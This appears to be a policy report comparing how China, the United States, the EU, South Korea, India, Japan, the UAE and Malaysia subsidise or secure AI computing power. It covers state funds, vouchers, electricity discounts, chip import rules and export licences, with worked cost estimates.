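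China's central government money usually passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a developer. In 2025, the finance ministry and the national planning agency set up a 100 billion yuan venture fund. It invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds. Private managers typically run the smaller funds and choose the companies.

Each investor can add conditions. A city may require a company to open an office or factory locally. Officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so a fund meant to wait 15 or 20 years for a return may press for one within five. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock exchange. In about two-thirds of these deals, the founder is personally liable. Money on these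 terms is closer to a loan than a gift, so an AI start-up that expects years of losses has good reason to avoid it.

Chinese chipmakers have received far more dedicated national funding than model developers. The "Big Fund", the main state investment fund for semiconductors, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about 687 billion in total. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, created in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan, which developers have to share with makers of robots, self-driving cars and other products. Rhodium expects the state to keep favouring chipmakers over frontier developers even if it invests more aggressively.

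State investors may have decided, though, that the leading developers are now worth the risk. In May 2026 DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money, was negotiating a funding round that valued it at about 300 billion yuan. The potential investors included state-backed funds, the national social security fund and the city of Hangzhou, according to a Caixin article reposted by Global Neighbours. If the state investors paid the same price as private ones, the deal would not be a subsidy, but it would still give DeepSeek money for training.

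### Vouchers, loans and public data

Chinese cities also pay part of developers' running costs. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which cover up to 30% of the cost of renting AI computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). By March 2026 the city was allocating one billion yuan a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026).

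The vouchers are subsidies in the strict sense, but they are small. If every voucher covered 30% of a bill, one billion yuan would support about 3.3 billion yuan of rentals, or 0.4% of what Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report, an analyst said that vouchers help with cost but not with scarcity. When chips are scarce, data-centre owners can raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy.

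Other vouchers go to companies that use models. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan to pay up to half the cost of using another company's language model, to a maximum of five million yuan. In July 2026 a development zone in Beijing opened a platform that gives local companies up to 65% off AI models at the time of use, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). The city pays the difference, so the developer receives its full price and gains customers.

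State banks have started to lend on similar terms. Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China offer "token loans" based on how much computing power or AI output a company uses, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026). The loans are usually several million yuan. Five million yuan would buy about 25 Nvidia H200s at $30,000 each, so these loans can help a small software company but will not pay for training a large model.

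Public support for data is more tentative. In June 2026 the National Data Administration published a plan to build high-quality datasets for particular industries and to explore trading data at prices based on tokens, according to *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Shanghai offers 100 million yuan of vouchers that cover up to 30% of a contract to buy training text or other data. Cheng (2025) found that legal and institutional restrictions limit Chinese developers' access to state-held data, which foreign observers often assume is unrestricted, and that AI firms often have reasons to prefer data from elsewhere.

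### The $295 billion data-centre plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Officials were still discussing the details.

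The $295 billion plan is less impressive than it looks. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025 as the total investment that new data infrastructure would attract. The research firm also notes that it comes to about $60 billion a year, while American hyperscalers plan to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone. The figure also can't simply be added to Rhodium's total, which already includes the state telecoms companies. However, the plan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and connecting the data centres to the power grid could raise the cost to five trillion yuan.

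James (2026) warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that China may also struggle to make enough chips for the plan. If Chinese suppliers can't fill the required 80% of the orders, the state companies will have to build more slowly or relax the rule.

The government wants to link existing data centres as well as build new ones. Wang reports that many of those built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and that investors have scrapped more than 100 projects. Beijing had made data centres a priority, so local governments rushed to build them, often without customers nearby. A national platform now lets companies rent from over 200 providers and has more than 10,000 business users, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

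The same article puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. If officials measured this at 16-bit precision, it would equal about 2.2 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million. The official figure therefore seems plausible as a count of installed chips, but it doesn't show how many are in use.

### How limits on foreign chips raise developers' costs

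Beijing also supports its chipmakers by restricting their competitors. In late 2025 it told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

Private companies also need China's permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, reviews each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A Chinese developer that wants these chips on the mainland therefore needs both a US export licence and Chinese approval, and for much of 2026 the Chinese approval was harder to get.

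In July officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total could be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 that their US licences allowed. Beijing wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested keeping them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, but Tom's Hardware reports that the city doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

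These rules work like a subsidy to Huawei and Cambricon, except that the developers pay for it. For example, a developer that would have bought 1,000 Nvidia chips at $30,000 each would need 3,000 Chinese chips if each did a third as much work. At $10,000 each, the Chinese chips would cost the same in total, but the developer would also have to pay for more servers, more electricity and engineers to adapt its software. At $15,000 each, the chips alone would cost $15 million more. If the Chinese chips were sold out, the developer would also have to wait.

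Chinese local governments provided cheaper electricity after several technology companies complained to regulators about the expense of running less efficient Chinese chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. Provincial budgets thus cover part of the cost created by the central government's preference for Chinese chips, and developers bear the rest. Figures for China's support to chipmakers would include neither part.

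Import approvals also affect competition among Chinese developers, because officials decide which companies have good enough reasons to import chips. Alibaba can explain its needs to the planning agency more easily than a new company can. A developer that gets 10,000 H200s has a large advantage over one that has to use slower chips, whatever vouchers the second one receives.

Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) see the approvals as a temporary way to relieve the shortage of training chips. In September the Chinese government signalled that it might also allow a new Nvidia chip for professional desktop computers, according to *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* (Liu). The government seems to loosen its limits when developers run short of chips, but to keep enough limits in place to guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers.

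### Electricity

China has a large advantage in electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | More than three times France's entire capacity, or well over 400 gigawatts | About 53 gigawatts, according to the Energy Information Administration |
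| Price to a data centre | About 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in some inland provinces, after a discount | About 9.1 cents on average |
| Time to connect | Government plans power stations and data-centre clusters together | Often years; new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies |

China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. Two-thirds of the increase should come from renewable sources, which don't always produce at full power, so the extra electricity will be less than the capacity figure suggests. Even so, there should be plenty for AI. China's data centres may use 400 to 600 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. That is about 4% to 6% of what the country generated in 2025.

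The price comparison is less certain. The Chinese price comes from a late-2025 Financial Times report on discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. These provinces cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use only Chinese chips, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. If 5.6 cents reflects a full 50% cut, the undiscounted price was about 11 cents, more than the American average. But China Daily gives a price of about 5 cents for green electricity in Inner Mongolia and doesn't mention a chip requirement. Power there may be cheap even without the discount, in which case the discount matters less than the location.

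Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI cluster because the chips are expensive. In a cluster of 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and last four years, the chips cost $75 million a year. At the world's average ratio of computing capacity to data-centre power, the cluster would draw about 17 megawatts and use 151 million kilowatt-hours a year if it ran constantly.

| | Chips per year | Electricity per year | Total | Change |
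|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, 11.2 cents | $75 million | $16.9 million | $91.9 million | |
| Half price, 5.6 cents | $75 million | $8.5 million | $83.5 million | −9% |
| Half price, but chips need 40% more power | $75 million | $11.8 million | $86.8 million | −6% |

Halving the price of electricity cuts the total cost by about 9%. The percentage would be smaller if the total included servers, networks and buildings. The last row is more realistic for China, since only data centres with Chinese chips get the discount and those chips use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20. In that row, the developer saves about $5 million a year. The saving disappears if Chinese chips cost 7% more than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing.

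American developers have more reason to worry about delays than about prices. If a company had already bought the same $300 million cluster and had to wait a year for a grid connection, it would lose $75 million of the chips' useful life, enough to pay for more than five years of electricity at 9.1 cents. Companies can reduce the loss by ordering chips later or generating their own power, but both have drawbacks. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens America's lead, though it would also benefit if the government sped up power projects.

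China's electricity supply would be a bigger advantage if the country had more chips. For now, it mainly lets Chinese companies run larger numbers of less efficient chips, as long as factories can supply them.

### Support in the United States

Private investors finance most of the American buildout. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, reports that the ten largest listed US companies in September 2026 all had a major stake in large-scale AI and made up over 35% of the US stock market's value. Even Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025, relies on money from SoftBank, Oracle and other investors.

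The clearest subsidies go to chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and the government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its plants in Arizona. The third round of China's Big Fund is about as large as the entire act. In August 2025 the Trump administration paid $8.9 billion for almost 10% of Intel, using mostly money the government had already promised the company as grants. Taxpayers can now share in any profits, so the deal is worth less to Intel than the original grants would have been. Chipmakers can also claim a tax credit of 35% of their investment in plants they start building by the end of 2026.

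Cloud companies benefit more from a tax law of July 2025, which lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. The total deduction is the same, but at a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, getting it sooner is worth about 2.6% of the purchase price. The write-off is open to every industry, so it probably isn't a subsidy that other countries could challenge. Most AI start-ups can't use it straight away because they have no taxable profits.

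US state governments give tax breaks aimed at data centres. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The legislature's auditors put the cost at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Because the exemption favours one industry, it is a subsidy in the strict sense.

The US government collects its share of H200 sales through a 25% chip tariff, but it exempts chips for American data centres. The exemption saves cloud companies a great deal compared with paying the new tariff, but it doesn't reduce their costs below what they were before the tariff was introduced.

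The next table applies these measures to the $300 million cluster from the electricity example.

| Measure | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Chinese power discount over four years, Chinese chips | $20 million |
| US first-year write-off | $8 million |
| Sales-tax exemption in northern Virginia, at 6% | $18 million |
| Exemption from the 25% US chip tariff | $75 million |

Even without the tariff exemption, a profitable company building in northern Virginia would save about $26 million, somewhat more than a Chinese company would save on electricity. The comparison leaves out China's cash incentives. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports that these come on top of the power discounts and could cover a data centre's running costs for about a year. The comparison also leaves out other American support, such as local property-tax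 breaks. Still, the figures suggest that both countries subsidise data centres.

The federal government also helps with land, permits and power. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for development, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Leasing out a federal site is a subsidy only if the rent is below the market rate, and a faster permit isn't a subsidy. Cheap public credit is more clearly one. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

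Government contracts bring model developers relatively little revenue. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even if all four were paid in full in a single year, the total would be less than 1% of the annual revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic now report. A contract at a fair price is a purchase, not a subsidy, though it can help a developer win other customers.

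Research programmes mostly help people outside the leading companies. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot run by the National Science Foundation, gives academics computing time that companies and agencies have donated. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, aims to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. Hyperscalers get far more from tax relief than universities get from these programmes, although universities need the help more.

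The two systems favour different companies. American tax breaks grow with a company's spending and profits, so they help the largest firms most. Chinese vouchers have a maximum value and can help a start-up that has never made a profit. But China's largest support programmes are for chipmakers, and the limits on foreign chips make it more expensive for developers to avoid using Chinese ones.

### Are Chinese models cheap because of subsidies?

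In January 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Financial Times that Chinese government subsidies let Chinese AI companies undercut American ones. Microsoft competes with these companies for customers in Africa and other developing markets. Chinese companies and state media usually attribute the low prices to efficient models, open-source development and fierce competition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company set its prices slightly above cost.

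The subsidies for running models are too small to explain large price differences. A 50% discount on electricity lowers the cost of a cluster by at most 9%. Shanghai's computing vouchers cover up to 30% of a bill, but they apply to only a tiny share of the country's computing. Vouchers for using models lower the price for companies in Shanghai or Beijing, so they can't explain why a customer in Ethiopia pays less.

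DeepSeek's own published figures support Liang's account. Over 24 hours in February 2025, it used an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia H800s each. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, roughly the market price, the servers cost $87,072. If DeepSeek had charged every user the full price of its R1 model, it would have earned $562,027. Its actual revenue was much lower, because many people used the service free or at a discount. But a quarter of the $562,027 would have covered the cost of running the models without a subsidy. The calculation leaves out research, training and salaries.

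DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so American cloud companies also sell access to them, at broadly similar prices. These companies pay American electricity bills and get no Chinese vouchers, so unless they are all selling at a loss, the models must be cheap to run.

Smith's argument is stronger for the cost of developing models. An American company that hosts a Chinese model doesn't have to recover what it cost to train, and a Chinese developer with patient state investors may not have to recover it soon either. DeepSeek is a poor example, because it offered low prices for two years before it considered taking state money. Zhipu, which has had state investors for longer, is a better one. But American investors also fund large losses at OpenAI and other developers, and customers benefit from low prices there too. The argument therefore depends on whether China's state funds accept losses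 that private investors would not, and the buy-back terms in most Chinese deals suggest that many of them don't.

State money has probably lowered prices indirectly, by funding too many competitors. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and Wang says the resulting price war cut the cost of using them by more than 90%. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and draft changes to the pricing law would ban sales below cost. The proposed ban suggests that not every company charges more than its costs, as Liang says DeepSeek does. But because the government is trying to stop the price war, it doesn't quite match the deliberate undercutting that Smith described.

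### Research on the effects of Chinese state funding

Governments choose companies for a reason, so comparing funded companies with unfunded ones would not show what the money achieved. The best study of this problem, by the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, concerns data rather than money. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023) examines Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with the police. Some contracts were in places with many surveillance cameras, which gave the company access to a lot of video, while others were in places with few cameras.

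After winning police contracts, companies with data-rich contracts increased the number of commercial software products they released significantly more than those with data-poor ones. Since both groups had police contracts, the money or prestige of a government customer is unlikely to explain the difference. The result suggests that access to government data helped companies build products for other buyers.

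The result may not apply to language models. Police video is very useful for training facial recognition, but chatbots learn mainly from text, and the police don't have most of that text. Cheng's finding that companies often prefer non-government data is another reason for caution.

The evidence on state investment is weaker. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, reports that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. These funds invested in more of the country than private funds did, including poorer regions, and chose AI companies that had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private investors chose.

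This could mean that state money helps companies that private investors overlook. But a company with two software products can double its output more easily than one with 50, so some of the faster growth would probably have happened anyway. The funds may also have picked companies that were about to win local government contracts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the funded companies with similar ones that narrowly missed out. They would also have to count the companies that failed. Wang cites a figure of about 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered in two years.

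## How other countries obtain computing power for their developers

Most countries cannot copy the American or Chinese system because they make no advanced AI chips and have no hyperscaler of their own. Their developers depend on imported processors or foreign cloud companies. Governments that want to change this have taken three approaches. The European Union plans to buy computing time on very large clusters that private companies will build. South Korea rents chips and gives a few chosen developers access to them. The United Arab Emirates has promised the US government investment in return for chip export licences.

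### The EU's planned gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train leading models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum size as 75,000 advanced chips at four of the sites and 100,000 at the other three, a total of 600,000. If each chip were as powerful as an Nvidia B200, together they would match the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, or 8% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The plan would cost about €30 billion ($34 billion). According to DW, €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and the rest from private investors.

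The EU and participating governments will promise to buy computing time from AI gigafactories once they are running, but won't pay for their construction, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The builders have to raise the construction money first, although they can show lenders that they have a guaranteed customer.

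The sites would grow in two phases. The table's funding limits come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. The tender sets the sizes as multiples of Europe's most powerful public AI machine, so the first-phase chip numbers are based on an assumed total of about 25,000 chips in that machine.

| | Each of four smaller sites | Each of three larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | About 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
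| Chips in the second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money in the second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The first phase totals €1 billion of EU money, which is all the EU has firmly committed. The other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have yet to agree on. The secured money therefore supports about 250,000 chips rather than 600,000.

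Researchers, public bodies and companies in the participating countries will be able to use the gigafactories, with a particular focus on start-ups, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender and Europe's shared supercomputers. But if member states only match the EU's share, public purchases will cover about a third of the cost of the computing equipment, and operators will need other customers for most of their capacity. Open Future points out that the tender lets hyperscalers become "anchor customers", and that the services they sell from a gigafactory need not meet the tender's sovereignty conditions.

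In October 2025 Interface, a European technology policy think tank, counted only one European lab with workloads large enough to fill an AI gigafactory, France's Mistral. Mistral has since borrowed $830 million for its own data centres. American cloud companies could therefore become some of the largest users of the gigafactory project, which is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on those companies. Most of the chips will also be American, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them.

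Bids to build the EU's AI gigafactories were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the European Commission had received none and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then does not necessarily mean the plan is failing, because consortia often submit at the last moment, and the Commission says 77 groups had earlier expressed interest in building at 60 sites. A second delay is more worrying. On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline for the four smaller sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished approving their share of the money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

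In early December, the EU had no gigafactories and had not chosen anyone to build them. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028. If Nvidia's best chips keep improving at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, they will by then be almost three times as fast as when the tender opened. Builders can order the newer chips, but a site with 75,000 leading chips will be less impressive then than it would be today.

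Europe has 12 shared supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, and a programme of 19 smaller "AI factories", some of which are not yet running. Researchers and companies apply for time on the supercomputers in regular calls. By January 2026 the organisers had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, where a node is one server (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The average award was about 62,000 node hours, which would be about 250,000 chip hours if every node had four AI chips. DeepSeek used 2.79 million chip hours to train V3, on faster chips than many of these machines have. The existing system can support a great deal of research, but a typical award would be far too small to train a leading model.

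### South Korea's competition for developers

South Korea concentrated its support on a few companies. In June 2025, its government launched a competition to build a national AI model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government picked five teams, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages.

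In August 2026 the science ministry kept three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reported that the ministry offered them about 1,000 graphics processors for the second half of the year and valued the support at 40 billion won ($28 million) per team. Officials did not say whether each team would get 1,000 chips or all three would share them. The valuation suggests 1,000 each, because the price would then be about $6.40 per chip per hour. If the teams shared the chips, it would be about $19, far above the $7.19 that Asian data centres were charging for the newer B300 in November.

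A thousand B200 chips running for six months at 16-bit precision and 40% of their peak speed would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times as many as Alibaba needed to train Qwen3-235B and about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. It would be enough for a Korean team to train a good open model of the kind that Chinese developers released in 2025, as long as the team did not spend most of the six months on experiments.

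SK Telecom's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor. The company's average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. LG's research co-head said his team had to build a much bigger model because small ones alone could not close the gap with the global leaders. The competition can't be credited with all five of the notable models that South Korea produced in 2025, since it began only in the middle of the year and LG and others had trained models before then.

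This programme gave local developers compute, but it also gave officials influence over what they built. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, whose model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Reusing a good open component saves compute, so the ministry was in effect asking teams to use more compute to prove their independence. A company that is good at research can also lose its chips to one that is better at products. In August the ministry dropped Motif Technologies, a start-up, despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Benchmarks made up 40 of the 100 points, expert judgements 35 and user ratings 25, and officials said Motif's model was less usable than its rivals.

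Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that South Korea's government will probably choose two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate programme for frontier models in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.2 billion). That is 39 times the value of the chips it gave the three teams for the current round. The larger sum suggests that officials no longer think 1,000 chips per team will be enough to reach 95% of frontier performance.

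### Subsidised chips in India and Japan

India spreads its support across more developers, most of whom receive less. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion). The programme pays up to 40% of the cost when start-ups and researchers rent chips from private Indian data centres. By late 2025 it covered about 38,000 chips at an average price of about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour, far below what most Western developers pay.

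Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, was the biggest early recipient, with 4,096 H100s for six months. Those chips have about the same total processing performance as 1,800 B200s, more than each Korean team received in the latest round. Early in 2026, Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained itself.

Japan subsidises both the developers that use chips and the companies that own them. Its GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, covers part of the computing costs of developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. The government has also subsidised Japanese cloud companies, including up to 50 billion yen for Sakura Internet, so that developers can rent computing power in Japan. In December 2025 Japanese media reported a larger plan to put about one trillion yen over five years into a new company, backed by SoftBank and Preferred Networks,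 that would build a national model.

Both countries use mostly American chips, but local companies own the data centres and decide how to run them. A Japanese developer with a GENIAC subsidy can also rent computing power from an American cloud provider, in which case part of the subsidy goes abroad.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates has more money than India or South Korea but has needed US licences for advanced chips since 2023. US officials worried that chips might reach China through Emirati companies, particularly G42, an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi that had used Huawei equipment. G42 agreed to remove the equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

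In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the UAE announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At the world's average ratio of chips to power capacity, it could run 2.9 million H100-equivalents, about as many as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It also promised to pay for American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to align its security rules with Washington's to prevent diversion.

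Reuters reported that month that the preliminary terms would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. American companies would get 80% and G42 20%. G42 builds the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of what the preliminary terms would have given it each year. The department said the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, got a licence for the same number. The Saudi government had just raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

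Microsoft said in the same month that it held licences for its Emirati data centres equivalent to 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. If it measured this by total processing performance, the figure equals about 26,000 H100s, while G42's 35,000 chips equal about 80,000. G42's first licence would then have covered about three times as much computing power as Microsoft's licences, a better result for the local company than an 80–20 split in favour of American companies would suggest. But other American companies also had licences, so these two figures don't show the overall split.

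A licence for G42 also doesn't guarantee compute for Emirati developers, because G42 sells capacity to foreign customers. Those developers include the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which trains the Falcon models, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen, in September 2025. Models of that size need a few thousand chips at most. The campus will have far more capacity than these developers can use for years, and most of it will serve American companies and their customers.

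| Country | Chips | Who pays | What local developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (gigafactories) | 600,000 planned, none installed | Private investors first, then public buyers of computing time | Nothing yet; a share of the time from about 2028 |
| South Korea | Probably 1,000 for each of three teams | The government | Direct use for six months |
| India | About 38,000, shared | Users, with up to 40% from the government | Cheap rental, and large blocks for a few start-ups |
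| UAE | Up to 35,000 licensed to G42 in November 2025 | G42 and its partners | Whatever G42 and the American operators make available |

### Malaysia and the other newly licensed countries

Until November 2026, data-centre owners in Malaysia did not have to strike such a bargain because they could usually import Nvidia chips without a licence. The new rule puts Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil closer to the UAE's position, except that American companies need licences in the Gulf but not in these five countries. The US government can therefore refuse chips to a Malaysian company without slowing down Microsoft.

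The Commerce Department issued the rule without the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so the five governments had no formal chance to object. Malaysia had a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

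Malaysia's first reaction was cautious. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Shenzhen that data centres should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States had officially explained its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister told parliament that customs and other agencies would help review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

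By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said he had concerns about the restrictions but also had to consider the American companies that invest in Malaysia's semiconductor industry. Malaysia gives up little by accepting the rule for American companies, because the rule exempts them from the licence. His objection covers all other companies, including Malaysian and Chinese ones, but he can't overrule a US licence decision. He can keep approving their projects, and they can use Chinese chips if Huawei has any available.

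Malaysia has more influence over enforcement. Johari told parliament that his officials lacked proper records of who was buying Nvidia chips and asked the United States for the names of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips, but that rule covers only chips leaving the country. The United States will soon have much better data on chips entering Malaysia, because suppliers must report the chips they ship to American companies there and apply for licences to ship to anyone else. The two governments need each other's records to find diverted chips, and Malaysia could offer inspections in return for faster licences.

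The rule affects Malaysian developers as well as data-centre landlords. YTL, a conglomerate that builds Nvidia-powered data centres in Johor, also develops the Malay-language model ILMU. YTL now needs a licence for new chips, while a foreign rival can train a competing model at an American-owned data centre nearby. Developers without their own data centres will probably rent more computing power from American cloud companies.

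The other four countries differ in what they can offer and what they could lose. Singapore is a base for many companies that trade in or rent out chips, including Megaspeed, so the United States needs its cooperation. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud over server sales. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the government has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training, and S$150 million to help companies buy computing and AI services. If the full S$270 million were spent on chips at US$30,000 each, it would buy about 7,000. A public buyer with a good record on enforcement should have a fair chance of getting a licence for that many.

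Indonesia has a weaker case on diversion. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a data centre in Jakarta had installed about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a Shanghai company, INF Tech. The arrangement was legal at the time, but the remote-access rule now requires a licence at about a seventh of that volume. Thailand and Brazil have courted ByteDance's TikTok, which has announced plans to invest $8.8 billion in Thailand over five years and to build a data centre worth about 200 billion reais ($37 billion) in the Brazilian state of Ceará. The exemption for recommender systems may allow part of these projects to go ahead, but the companies that own the buildings will still need licences to import the chips.

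None of the five can match the UAE's investment pledges. Their best offers are power and land, which American hyperscalers already want, and help with enforcement. Governments could make local access a condition of planning permission, for example by requiring a hyperscaler to sell a share of its capacity to domestic developers at a fixed price. That would help a start-up in Jakarta or São Paulo more than a licence for a local data-centre owner would.

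### Is national compute worth the money?

The best argument for public compute concerns companies that will never train a leading chatbot. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) draws on interviews with five Polish start-ups in health care, space and defence, four business and research organisations, and the operator of one of Poland's two planned AI factories. The start-ups welcomed free computing time if they could get it quickly, keep their data safe and move easily to a commercial cloud later. They valued technical help and access to data as much as computing time, and gigafactories mattered little to them. The study is small, and neither Polish site was running yet, so the start-ups were describing what they expected to need. Their interest in free computing time may overstate how much they would use it.

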